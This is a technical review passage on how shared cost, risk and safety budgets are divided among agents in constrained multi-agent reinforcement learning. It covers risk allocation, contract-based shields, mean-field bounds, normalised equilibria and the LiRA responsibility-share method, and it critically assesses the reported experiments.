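With the larger margin, the team's total practically never exceeds 300, which is now more than 23 standard deviations above the expected total. Yet in 63% of episodes at least one agent exceeds its own limit of 3. To be 99% sure that no agent does, each would need a margin of about 3.72, or 372 for the team, which is more than the whole limit.

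Pooling helps because one agent's high cost usually coincides with another's low one. If the costs are independent, pooling shrinks the margin by a factor of √N, which is 10 here. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between every pair of costs raises the pooled margin from 23 to 77. If all the costs rise and fall together, as the electricity use of neighbouring buildings might in a heat wave, the pooled margin is 233 and sharing a reserve has no benefit.

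### The union bound

Some limits apply to the probability that anything goes wrong, such as a 10% limit on the probability that at least one vehicle in a fleet crashes. Designers usually split such a limit with the union bound, also called Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of ten agents has at most a 1% probability of failing, the probability that at least one fails is at most 10%, whether or not the failures are independent.

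The bound is exact only if no two agents ever fail together. Suppose instead that drones fail only in storms that bring them all down. The team's failure probability is then the same as one drone's, so each drone could be allowed the full 10%. If each is limited to 1%, the team uses only a tenth of the risk it is allowed.

The loss is small when failures are independent. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of failure, the team's failure probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the exact calculation would allow each agent 1.05% instead of 1%. The union bound wastes the most when failures coincide, unlike separate reserves, which waste the most when costs are independent.

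### Risk for the agents that gain most from it

The union bound allows unequal shares as long as they add up to no more than the limit. In *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) optimised the shares, which they call risk allocation, and tested the idea on depth planning for an underwater vehicle.

Their early work concerns a single system that must avoid many possible failures over time, such as hitting a wall at any step of its route. An earlier method by Blackmore and colleagues had given every possible failure the same share of the risk. Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, start from equal shares too, but then improve them. Each share determines how far the planned route must stay from one boundary, and a smaller share means a wider margin. The algorithm repeats four steps:

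1. Compute the best plan for the current margins.
2. Find the boundaries where the plan doesn't come right up to the margin. These have more risk than they use.
3. Take back some of the unused risk. The current plan is still allowed.
4. Give that risk to the boundaries where the margin does hold the plan back.

No round can make the best plan worse, because the old plan always remains available. The same procedure would fix the equal split among ten agents. Suppose each round moves half of what the eight idle agents still hold to the two busy agents. The first round moves 4 units, which raises each busy agent from 1 unit to 3. The second moves 2 more and raises each to 4, and the third raises each to 4.5. Further rounds bring each closer to the 5 it needs.

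This procedure helps only when some agent isn't using its full share of the risk. In the example with two agents and a budget of 5, both use their full 2.5, so there is nothing to take back and the reward stays at 32.5 instead of 37. Ono and Williams's algorithm stops when every constraint limits the plan, though they note that the shares may not be optimal at that point.

Putting a price on risk avoids this problem. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2010) has agents buy risk in a simulated market. In one example, a tanker aircraft drops water on a forest fire while a reconnaissance aircraft watches it. The mission fails if either aircraft is lost, and the probability of failure is limited to 0.1%. Both aircraft perform better flying low, which is riskier, but the tanker gains more from it. The tanker should therefore take most of the risk while the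 reconnaissance aircraft stays high.

At a price p, each agent picks the amount of risk Δ_i that minimises

(operating cost of its best plan with risk Δ_i) + pΔ_i

The price rises when the agents together want more risk than the limit allows and falls when they want less. The price is again a multiplier, but here each agent pays only for its own share. Agents that gain a lot from risk buy a lot of it, and at the final price a little more risk would be worth the same to every buyer. In the two-agent example, the agents buy 3 and 0 units at a price of 6, which leaves 2 units of the budget unsold. At a price of 2 they want 5 and 2, which exceeds the budget. At a price of 4 they buy 4 and 1, which is the best split.

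Economists' usual price rule, a change in proportion to excess demand, can converge slowly or not at all. Ono and Williams use a standard root-finding algorithm, Brent's method, which is certain to find the price as long as total demand changes continuously with it. They call the result MIRA and compared its average computing time, in seconds, over ten runs for each team size:

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
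|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 6.4 | 18.1 | 37.5 |
| One central optimisation | 13.9 | 63.8 | 318.5 |
| Proportional price changes | 80.6 | 540.5 | 797.8 |

The times leave out communication delays, and the comparison covers only speed, not how much better the aircraft would do than with equal shares of risk. The method also assumes that the agents affect each other only through the risk limit. It still uses the union bound, so if failures tend to coincide, even the best shares add up to less risk than the team could safely take.

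### Changing the limits during training

The market works because each agent can compute its best plan at any price. A learning agent has to learn what extra budget is worth to it, so its limit may need to change during training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) proposes a scheme called DCC, in which the limits change this way. Battery-powered devices process data themselves or send it to a shared server (offloading). Offloading saves a device energy, but the server slows down as more devices use it. Each device has a limit f_i on how often it may offload in the long run.

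Learning runs at three speeds. The fastest process improves each device's policy under a fixed penalty on offloading. A slower one adjusts the penalty until the device meets its limit, exactly as in a single-agent problem. The slowest changes the limits, and the devices need to communicate only for this step.

Between those updates, each device assumes that the other devices offload as often as their limits allow. It replaces the actual number of devices at the server with 1 plus the sum of the other devices' limits, so their behaviour no longer adds noise to its signal. The substitution is exact if the delay grows linearly with the number of devices. Fox and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that offloading is attractive enough for devices to use their whole allowance. If some don't, the others will overestimate congestion and offload too little.

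Raising one device's limit helps that device and slows down the rest. The benefit is proportional to the device's multiplier. To find the harm, multiply each other device's offloading rate by the extra delay it experiences, then add up the results. Suppose ten devices each offload 10% of the time and every additional device at the server adds a penalty of 1. Raising one limit then harms the other nine at a rate of 9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 per unit, so the device must gain more than that for the change to be worthwhile. Fox and colleagues confirmed the link between benefit and multiplier in small systems they could solve exactly. In the main experiments, they estimated both effects by changing the limits slightly and retraining, which takes three policy evaluations per device regardless of team size.

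The tests used toy problems with 10 to 50 devices and started from limits that banned offloading altogether. After five updates of the limits, DCC did better than independent learners at every team size. The independent learners offloaded far too often, and in the larger systems they did worse than devices that never offloaded. MAPPO was competitive in small systems but got much worse as the number of devices grew. With ten devices and about six times as much training, it became comparable to DCC.

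These results support using adjustable limits for coordination, but they don't test how to divide a fixed budget. The limits in DCC don't have to add up to a given total, because the method also chooses the total amount of offloading. Fox and colleagues don't compare DCC with the best fixed set of equal limits either. For a fixed budget, the natural version would move budget from agents with low multipliers to agents with high ones. In the two-agent example, this would shift budget from the second agent to the first until both multipliers reached 4.

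### Shields and the actions they forbid

The same loss arises when designers divide permissions to act among the agents. A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to block any action that could lead to a violation. It enforces rules that the team must never break, so it is like a budget of zero violations.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1, and the team gets the highest reward when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. A central shield blocks only the unsafe pair. Separate shields must each approve or block their own agent's action without information about the other's. If an action has to be safe whatever the teammate does, neither agent may ever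 choose 1, so the team can't use its best pair of actions.

The loss grows with the number of agents. If at most one of ten agents may choose 1, there are 11 safe joint actions, but shields built this way allow only the one in which every agent chooses 0.

Adalat and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to do better. Melcer and colleagues start from a joint action known to be safe and add to each agent's permitted actions as long as every combination stays safe. In the example, this could free one agent to choose 0 or 1 while the other stays at 0, but the choice is based only on safety, not on which agent's freedom would earn more reward. Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in order and let each one rely on guarantees from those before it, so their method can't handle cases where two agents need to rely on each other.

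### Contracts between agents

Adalat and colleagues use contracts instead. A contract gives every agent an obligation, written in a formal language for stating what must always hold. Together, the obligations must imply the team's safety rule. In the example, the second agent's obligation could be to always choose 0. The first agent's shield can then assume this and permit both of that agent's actions.

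Relying on each other's promises could become circular, with each agent safe only because the other is assumed to be. The method avoids this by checking the whole contract at once. It begins with a list of every situation in which no agent has broken an obligation. For each situation, it looks for a non-empty set of permitted actions for every agent, such that all combinations of those actions lead only to situations still on the list. If no such sets exist, it removes the situation. Removing one situation can make others unsafe, so the method repeats the check until the list stops changing. If the starting situation is still on the list, the method certifies the contract and uses the sets of permitted actions as the agents' shields.

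Once the shared limit is split into separate permissions, any combination of permitted actions is safe. The agents don't need to communicate while acting, but each must be able to work out its current permissions from its own observations.

In Pressure Plate, one of the test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the holders are free to leave their plates, the runner's shield never lets it through a door. The contract obliges the holders to stay until the runner has arrived, so the shield can let it through.

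A certified contract can still yield low reward, so the method collects many and chooses among them during training. It trains the agents for a few episodes under one contract, records the team's reward, and gradually favours the contracts with the best recent results while still trying the others. It changes contracts only between episodes, and since every contract on the list is certified, trying a bad one lowers reward without making the agents unsafe. Adalat and colleagues prove that if any contract on the list allows the best safe deterministic policy, nothing is lost by using contracts. Whether the list contains such a contract depends on how many candidates the designer can check.

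Agents sometimes earn more reward under a stricter contract, because having fewer actions to choose from makes it easier to learn to coordinate. The number of blocked actions is therefore a bad measure of excessive caution, as is the unspent fraction of a budget.

The experiments covered six cooperative environments and 15 algorithms, with three runs of a million steps each. In three of the environments, the designers could build ordinary separate shields for the full safety rule. There, contract shields led to higher rewards, which approached those of a shielded central controller. In a warehouse task and a route-planning task, no ordinary separate shield could guarantee the rule. In Pressure Plate, the only workable one kept the runner away from the doors.

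Adalat and colleagues report the rewards as learning curves without final figures, so the gains are hard to quantify. The choice of contracts was also narrow. They considered up to 12,001 candidates in one environment and certified up to 390 in another, but at most two certified contracts in any environment required more than the safety rule itself. The method also needs a finite model of the environment and handles only rules that the team must never break. A budget that allows some violations would need obligations about probabilities, which they leave for future work.

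### Treating a large team as a population

With thousands of similar agents, a designer can avoid setting individual limits by planning for the whole population. In a mean-field model, each agent's reward, cost and next state depend only on its own state and action and on the distribution of states and actions across the population. If the population is infinitely large, chance evens out and this distribution changes predictably. The designer can then use one representative agent to describe everyone, which reduces the multi-agent problem to a single-agent problem.

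A real team is finite, so its average cost can differ from the model's prediction. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, prove that for any given policy the difference is at most an amount G_C that grows in proportion to

(√|X| + √|U|) / √N

where |X| is the number of states an agent can be in and |U| the number of actions it can take. The reward has a similar bound, G_R. With 10 states and 2 actions, the expression is 0.46 for 100 agents and 0.046 for 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many agents. If rewards, costs and transitions don't depend on how actions are distributed across the population, the number of actions drops out of the formula.

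Because of this error, a policy that exactly meets the limit in the infinite model might exceed it by up to G_C in the real team. Mondal and colleagues therefore tighten the limit by G_C before solving the model, so the resulting policy is certain to meet the original limit with N agents. The team may leave this deliberate reserve unused. Per agent, the reserve shrinks as 1/√N, like a pooled reserve against independent variations, but it covers the model's error rather than bad luck in single episodes.

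To find out how much reward the reserve costs, they compare three problems: the real team with its original limit, the infinite population with the limit tightened by G_C, and the real team with the limit tightened by 2G_C. Any policy allowed in the third problem is allowed in the second, and any policy allowed in the second is allowed in the first. The best reward in the infinite model must therefore lie between the best rewards of the two finite problems, give or take G_R. The remaining step is to show that tightening the limit by 2G_C doesn't lower the finite team's best reward by much. Altogether, the policy loses at most

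2G_R + G_C × 4M_R / (ζ₀(1 − γ))

Here M_R is the largest possible reward per step, and ζ₀ is the amount by which some policy can stay below the limit. If even the best policy can barely meet the limit, ζ₀ is small and the guarantee is weak. With M_R = 1, ζ₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a reserve of 0.05 could lower the total reward by up to 2, on a range from −10 to 10. This is a worst case, so the real loss may be much smaller.

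Solving the infinite model by trial and error introduces further errors, and Mondal and colleagues tighten the limit by 2G_C for their learning algorithm. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows as the inverse sixth power of the error, so making the error ten times smaller takes a million times as many samples. They expect a newer algorithm to reduce the sixth power to a square but have not verified this.

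The theorem also requires an agent's transitions to depend only weakly on the rest of the population, because otherwise small errors grow from step to step. It compares the policy only with other policies that all agents share. At the two-robot crossing, the best shared policy earned a fifth of what the robots could earn with different policies. The mean-field error wouldn't include this kind of loss.

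In the experiment, competing firms each decided at every step whether to invest in the quality of their product. Investing cost 1 and improved quality less when the industry's average was already high. A firm that always invested would have a total discounted cost of 10, and the limit was 5. Over 25 runs, the gap between the finite industry's reward and the model's prediction narrowed as the number of firms grew, and the cost stayed below 5. Both rewards came from the same policy, so the experiment tests the model's accuracy, not how much more the firms could have earned with the best policy for their actual number.

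## Who should hold back

A designer can keep one shared limit, rather than splitting the budget into separate ones, and penalize some agents more than others for the same cost. This choice matters most when agents have their own rewards, as the buildings in CityLearn do. Such agents can settle into many different arrangements under one budget, some much worse for the group than others.

### Many equilibria under one budget

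The two agents from the earlier example share a budget of 5, cause costs x₁ and x₂, and receive rewards of 12x₁ − x₁² and 6x₂ − x₂². This time no designer sets their limits, and each agent maximizes only its own reward. Without a budget, the first would choose x₁ = 6 and the second x₂ = 3.

At 2.5 each, both would gain by doing more, but the budget has run out and neither can make the other do less. Like the identical robots at the crossing, they are in a generalised Nash equilibrium. Other players' choices affect a player's reward in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but in a generalised one they also affect which choices the player has, as Shikhman (2022) explains in *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria*.

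Every other split that uses the whole budget is an equilibrium too, as long as the second agent's part is no more than 3:

| x₁ | x₂ | Total reward | Value of a little more budget to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 35 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 37 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 29 | 8 | 0 |

The total cost is 5 in every row, but the total reward ranges from 29 to 37, so the differences come entirely from how much each agent holds back. The second agent would have to give up 1.5 units to move from 2.5 each to the best split. Its own reward would fall from 8.75 to 5 while the first agent's rose from 23.75 to 32, so its own reward gives it no reason to do that. Shikhman notes that shared constraints usually produce lines or surfaces of equilibria like these instead of isolated points.

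The values in the last two columns of the table are also penalty rates. Penalizing each agent i by its own value, μ_i, per unit of cost would keep the pair at the corresponding split. In this example, choosing an equilibrium amounts to choosing the ratio between the agents' multipliers.

### Rosen's normalised equilibrium

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied games in which one player's limits can depend on everyone's choices. The normalised equilibrium, which comes from this work, fixes the ratios of the multipliers in advance:

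r₁μ₁ = r₂μ₂ = … = r_Nμ_N

The designer picks the positive numbers r_i, and the overall level of the multipliers adjusts until the players meet the limit. In the example, equal values of r select the split (4, 1), and r = (1, 7) selects the split (2.5, 2.5).

Such an equilibrium exists for any positive r if each player's reward is concave in its own choice, the set of allowed joint choices is convex and bounded, and some joint choice stays strictly within the limits. The proof uses a hypothetical planner who starts from some joint choice x and picks new choices for everyone at once, within the shared limit. The planner maximises the sum of the players' rewards, weighted by r, but calculates each player's reward as if the others were still at x. A fixed-point theorem guarantees an x that the planner would not change. The planner's problem has a single multiplier Λ, so at that x each player's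 own optimality condition holds with the multiplier Λ/r_i, which gives the required ratio.

Not every equilibrium is normalised. At the split (2, 3), the second agent would gain nothing from a larger share, so its multiplier is 0 while the first agent's is 8, and no positive r gives that pair of multipliers. Shikhman also gives an example in which a player's choice is optimal but no multiplier describes it, because of the shape of the limit around that point.

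Most work gives every agent the same multiplier on a shared constraint. According to *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025), this assumption has become standard, partly because ready-made solvers can handle the resulting problem, and many papers don't mention it. It can give strange answers, as in a three-car example from Pustilnik and Borrelli's *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025). Car 2 cannot get past Car 3, which gains nothing from its own progress but benefits when Car 1 gets further ahead of Car 2. Speed is penalized, so we would expect Car 3 to stay slow and block Car 2. But equal multipliers penalize Car 3 as much as Car 2 for pressing against the shared constraint, so Car 3 speeds up and makes room. With a multiplier of zero, Car 3 would stay slow.

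### The price each agent should face

Suppose the designer wants to maximise social welfare, W = α₁J₁ + … + α_NJ_N, where J_i is agent i's expected total reward and α_i is its weight. Suppose also that no agent's actions affect another's reward. At the best point within the budget, every agent satisfies

α_i × (marginal reward) = λ × (marginal cost)

An agent penalized μ_i per unit of cost stops where its marginal reward equals μ_i times the marginal cost. The two conditions agree if μ_i = λ/α_i. With equal weights, all agents should therefore face the same penalty per unit of cost, as in the split (4, 1). If one agent's reward has four times the weight of another's, its penalty per unit should be a quarter as large.

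Economists studying pollution faced a similar question. Segerson's 1985 working paper, *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, considers farms that drain into the same stream. A regulator can measure the pollution in the water but can't tell which farm it came from, and the weather also affects how much arrives. Segerson proposes making every farm's payment depend on the total. Farm i pays t_i for every unit above a target and receives t_i for every unit below it. The regulator can also add a fixed penalty for missing the target, or use that penalty alone.

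Suppose a tonne of pollution does 6 units of damage and a farm can prevent it at a cost of 4. If the farm pays for all the damage, it prevents the tonne because doing so saves it 6. If two farms split the damage equally, prevention saves the farm only 3, so it lets the tonne run off. If ten farms split it, a farm gains only from prevention that costs less than 0.6 per tonne. This is free-riding, where each farm bears the full cost of its own restraint but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

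No division of the damage among the farms solves the problem, because their shares add up to one and a solution requires each farm to face the whole damage. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, identified the general solution for teams, which is for an outsider to run a payment scheme that doesn't balance. In Segerson's version, the farms' total payments can exceed the damage, and the subsidies in clean years can exceed the benefit. A real regulator has to fund those subsidies. In reinforcement learning no money changes hands, so a designer can penalize every agent for the full shared cost.

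Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that Holmstrom's solution leads to the best levels of effort when agents are risk-neutral, but not generally when they are risk-averse. Standard reinforcement learning agents maximise their average reward, so they count as risk-neutral. The same charges might work less well for agents that learn to avoid their worst outcomes.

Segerson's regulator needs estimates of the damage, the farms' costs and each farm's effect on the stream to set the right rates. A primal-dual method finds the overall penalty rate, λ, by itself, so it also corrects a uniform dilution, such as an equal split of the penalty, but not an uneven one. If one agent is penalised much less than the others, it carries on as before, λ rises, and the others hold back more to compensate. Whether this is free-riding or a sensible division of labour depends on how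 much reward each agent loses by holding back.

### Responsibility shares

Cao and colleagues turn this division into something that training can adjust. Their method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), gives agent i a responsibility share ρ_i. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. Agent i trains on

r_i − Nλρ_i c

where r_i is its own reward and c is the whole team's cost. With equal shares of 1/N, every agent pays λ, as in the plain method. With three buildings, λ = 1.1 and shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the charges per unit of cost are 1.65, 0.99 and 0.66. They add up to 3.3, the same as three equal charges. The multiplier λ still follows the team's total cost by the usual rule, so the shares affect who holds back without altering the budget. A team with several shared constraints can have different shares for each.

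An agent can deserve a large share simply because it can hold back with little loss of reward. Its share therefore doesn't measure blame, unlike attribution, which divides a cost according to how much each agent's actions influenced it.

Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes what the shares do once the agents reach an equilibrium. It has three main assumptions:

- Each agent's reward is a smooth, concave function of its own policy parameters, each cost is a smooth, convex function of all the parameters, and some joint policy stays strictly within every limit.
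- The agents' incentives are strongly monotone, with each agent's incentives divided by Nρ_i. Roughly, an agent's own choice must affect its incentives more than the other agents' choices do.
- The same limits bind for all the shares under consideration, with positive multipliers, and no binding limit is redundant at the equilibrium.

Under these assumptions, each set of positive shares selects exactly one normalised equilibrium, because strong monotonicity rules out a second. In that equilibrium, the agents' multipliers have the same ratios as their shares. The equilibrium moves smoothly as the shares change, and complementary slackness keeps the cost of every binding constraint at its budget as long as λ is positive. If moving the shares in some direction changes welfare at a nonzero rate, nearby shares give higher or lower welfare for the same cost.

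A small game from their paper shows the effect. Each of two agents picks a number u_i and earns −½(u_i − b_i)², so it would most like to choose b_i. The shared cost is ½(u₁ + u₂)². Let b = (2, 2) and let the budget be d = 2. If both agents chose 2, the cost would be 8. To use exactly the budget, their numbers must add up to 2. At equilibrium, each agent's marginal loss from holding back equals its charge times the marginal cost:

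2 − u_i = 2λρ_i(u₁ + u₂) = 4λρ_i

Adding the equations for the two agents gives 2 = 4λ, so λ = 0.5 for any shares, and u_i = 2 − 2ρ_i. Together the agents must cut back by 2, and they divide the cut in proportion to their shares. Now let the first agent's reward count four times as much as the second's:

| Shares | Actions | Cost | Welfare, weights (4, 1) | Welfare, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
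| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 2 | −2.5 | −1 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.6, 0.4 | 2 | −1.6 | −1.36 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 1.6 | 2 | −5.2 | −1.36 |

With weights of 4 and 1, the best shares are 0.2 and 0.8, because they are inversely proportional to the weights. With equal weights, equal shares are better than any other split.

The last column matters for the experiments because Cao and colleagues weight all agents equally in all four tasks. If unequal shares help there, the weights can't be the reason. The reason may be that the agents affect each other's rewards. In another game from Cao and colleagues, two agents each take part in two activities, A and B, and each activity has its own limit. The first agent's use of A harms the second agent, while the second agent's use of A helps the first. For B the effects are reversed. Neither agent's reward includes its effect on the other, so neither takes account of it.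 If the first agent has three quarters of the responsibility for A and one quarter for B, welfare is −0.375. If responsibility must be split the same way for both activities, the highest welfare possible at the same costs is −0.5.

Unequal shares can also help when the theorem doesn't apply, as with the two robots at the crossing, whose collision cost, pq, isn't convex. Suppose they are stuck at p = q = 0.1 with λ = 10, and the designer gives them shares of 0.2 and 0.8. Their charges per collision become 4 and 16. The first robot's slope is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the second's is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. If the robots have separate policies, the first learns to go more often and the second less often.

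### Learning the shares

Nobody can solve for the best shares when the policies are neural networks, so LiRA learns them by running short trials during training. One cycle has four steps:

1. Save the current state of training, including the policies, the critics and λ.
2. Start M independent trial continuations from this checkpoint. Each trains the agents for q updates with the current shares and collects new experience for every update.
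3. Measure the welfare of each trial's final policies in new episodes and estimate how a small change in the shares would have affected it.
4. Adjust the shares, discard the trials, go back to the checkpoint and train the agents for u updates with the new shares.

The estimate in step 3 is difficult because a change in the shares also changes the data. Suppose building 1 gets a larger share of the penalty. After one update it cools less, so its rooms are warmer in the next batch of experience, and the second update learns from those warmer rooms. If φ stands for the parameters that set the shares and V_q for the expected welfare after q updates, the gradient is

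∇V_q = E[ dW/dφ ] + E[ W × (s₀ + … + s_{q−1}) ]

The term E[dW/dφ], called direct unrolling, traces the effect of the shares through the calculations in each update while treating the experience as fixed. In the example, it computes the second update as if the rooms had stayed cold. The remaining term, the sampling correction, accounts for how the shares affect which experience is collected. Each score s_t measures how a small change in the shares would change the probability of collecting the batch used at update t. If high-welfare trials tended to use batches that a larger share for building 1 would have made more likely, the correction pushes that share up.

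The agents collect the first batch before the new shares have affected any policy, so that batch's score is zero. A trial therefore needs at least two updates for the correction to have any effect. To reduce noise in the estimate, LiRA subtracts the other trials' average welfare from each trial's welfare, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The formula is exact under regularity conditions, but the version used for CityLearn is an approximation. Cao and colleagues treat the advantages and the critics' targets as constants within each update, and the sampling correction doesn't make up for what this omits. They also hold λ fixed during the trials. They acknowledge that with neural-network policies, even the exact gradient isn't guaranteed to improve welfare.

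### Separate multipliers

The usual update rule cannot find the ratios between agents' multipliers if every multiplier follows the team's cost. Cao and colleagues use this setup as a baseline. The increment η(J_C − d) is the same for every agent, so multipliers that start equal stay equal, and multipliers that start 0.5 apart stay 0.5 apart unless one of them reaches zero. One agent's multiplier can be larger than another's only if it started larger. In CityLearn the three multipliers started equal, so this baseline gave exactly the same results as equal shares.

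Each multiplier could instead follow its own agent's cost, compared with an equal share of the budget, d/N. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* tests this on buildings that share a grid limit and can postpone their demand. The main set-up has two weakly connected groups, each with one building that has twice the demand of the others. Average grid use must stay below 27% of peak demand.

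The two high-demand buildings couldn't reduce their power use to an equal share of the grid limit, so their multipliers rose to the maximum allowed value of 15 and stayed there. The buildings stayed below the grid limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. When each building also moved its multiplier towards the average of its neighbours' multipliers, the same trained policies both met the limit and served their demand.

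Averaging works because one building's overuse then offsets another's underuse, so the common multiplier follows total use. All agents again share a single multiplier, which is correct when they are weighted equally and their rewards and costs are separate. The resulting cost was within 0.2% of a central controller's, and the method ran with up to 1,000 agents. However, averaging can't make an impossible limit achievable. With the limit at 20% of peak demand, unmet demand kept growing.

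### Four tests of learned shares

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with two alternatives, equal shares and separate multipliers that follow the team's cost. Besides CityLearn and Harvest, they used MABIM, an inventory simulation in which 400 agents each manage the stock of one product, and MetaDrive, a simulation with four cars. MABIM has limits on rejected orders at two warehouse–store links, and MetaDrive has a limit on safety events. The table gives averages and standard deviations over training runs, six for MetaDrive and three for each of the other tasks.

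| Task and measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn: welfare (thousands) | – | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| CityLearn: grid excess (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| MABIM: welfare (millions) | – | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| MABIM: rejections, link 1 (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
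| MABIM: rejections, link 2 (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest: welfare | – | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Harvest: cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| MetaDrive: welfare | – | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| MetaDrive: events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

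LiRA had the highest average welfare in all four tasks. But if the runs are treated as independent, the gain over equal shares is only 1.0 to 1.3 times its standard error in each task, so no single task gives strong evidence. The consistency across tasks is somewhat more encouraging. Cao and colleagues used the same seeds for every method, so comparing the methods run by run might be more precise than comparing their averages.

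The advertised gain of up to 29% comes from MetaDrive, where results vary very widely between runs. The gain there over separate multipliers is only 5%, although the teams using separate multipliers exceeded the limit on safety events. All the MetaDrive teams started from the same competent driving policy, so the comparison covers adjusting a trained team, not training one from scratch.

In MABIM, the gain is under 1%. Every method still exceeded the budget for the first link, LiRA by about 5%, so none of these teams was a valid solution. The agents also had only 50 updates, and λ would still have been rising because cost was above the budget. But LiRA improved welfare while bringing the first link closer to its limit, so the gain can't come just from using more of that link's budget.

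Harvest is the hardest result to interpret. Only a comparison with an unconstrained team could show whether its cost limit binds. The cost is also about half the budget, so the multiplier λ should fall to zero, which would make every agent's charge zero whatever its share. If learned shares helped in Harvest, they presumably did so earlier in training, while λ was still positive.

In CityLearn, the average costs are within the budget, but some teams exceeded it. The averages and standard deviations over three runs imply that at least one LiRA team exceeded the budget by more than 4 kWh, and at least one team with equal shares by about 3 kWh.

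The CityLearn result also depends heavily on LiRA's settings. The main experiment used trials of two updates, eight trials per cycle and a step size of 0.05 for the shares. Cao and colleagues varied one setting at a time, on the same three seeds:

| Change from the main setting | Welfare (thousands) | Grid excess (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14.51 | 28.73 |
| Trials of 3 updates | −18.13 | 29.34 |
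| Trials of 4 updates | −19.03 | 31.52 |
| 4 trials | −16.02 | 28.91 |
| 12 trials | −16.68 | 29.12 |
| Step size 0.025 | −20.67 | 32.97 |
| Step size 0.10 | −15.78 | 32.75 |

Three of the six alternatives did worse than equal shares, which had a welfare of −16.87, and all six exceeded the budget on average. Twelve trials did worse than eight, which is odd because more trials should make the estimated gradient more accurate. The differences may be mostly noise, in which case the reported gain comes partly from picking the best result out of seven settings.

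LiRA also needs much more data than equal shares. In each CityLearn cycle, the buildings train on ten batches of 12 steps, and LiRA uses another 24 batches of the same length to choose the shares. The buildings train on only 3,600 steps in all, about five times the length of the evaluation. A team with equal shares might have closed some of the gap if it had trained on the extra data.

### What the buildings did

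For one of the three CityLearn seeds, Cao and colleagues examined the buildings separately. With equal shares, Building 1 was too cold for 314 of the 719 steps and Building 2 for 232, while Building 3 was too warm for 318. LiRA gave the two cold buildings larger shares:

| Building | Learned share | Change in electricity (kWh) | Change in comfort reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 | +4,430 |
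| 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 | +480 |
| 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 | −30 |

Buildings 1 and 2 cooled less, and the number of steps in which they were too cold fell to 269 and 164. Building 2 gained less comfort because it had been less cold at first and was now too warm more often. Building 3 also cooled less despite its smaller share, but its comfort hardly changed. Over 90% of the gain came from Building 1. The total gain, 4,880, was more than twice the average over the three seeds, so this was a favourable run.

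Cao and colleagues attribute the gain to the cold buildings, which save electricity and become more comfortable when they cool less. That makes sense, but it isn't the mechanism in Theorem 1. At an equilibrium, no building could improve its own comfort while using less electricity, because it would already have made that change. Building 1 should have learned to cool less from its own comfort reward, even without a penalty. The larger share seems to have sped up a change that the half-trained policy would eventually have made anyway. If so, the benefit might shrink with longer training, since equal prices are the theoretical optimum for equally weighted buildings that don't affect each other's comfort.

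LiRA's shares are also the same in every situation, so a building bears the same share of the burden at midnight as in the late-afternoon peak. *Learning Safety Burden Allocation by Equilibrium Response* (Cao et al., 2026) opens with an example in which two delivery robots meet in a corridor and the one with an urgent package should go first. Fixed shares can ensure this only if the same robot always carries the urgent packages. The paper also describes a version in which a network sets the shares from the current state of the whole team. This version can shift the burden from moment to moment, but it requires learning a whole function instead of a few numbers.

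## Which agent caused the cost

When a team exceeds a shared limit, a designer can ask whose actions raised the cost or who could have prevented the excess with the least loss of reward. The answers often differ. Suppose a hospital and an office share a cap of 10 kWh an hour, and the hospital uses 9 kWh while the office uses 3. The hospital uses most of the electricity, but the office could probably save 2 kWh with much less harm. The responsibility shares that Cao and colleagues learn concern the loss of reward, whereas attribution concerns each agent's influence on the cost.

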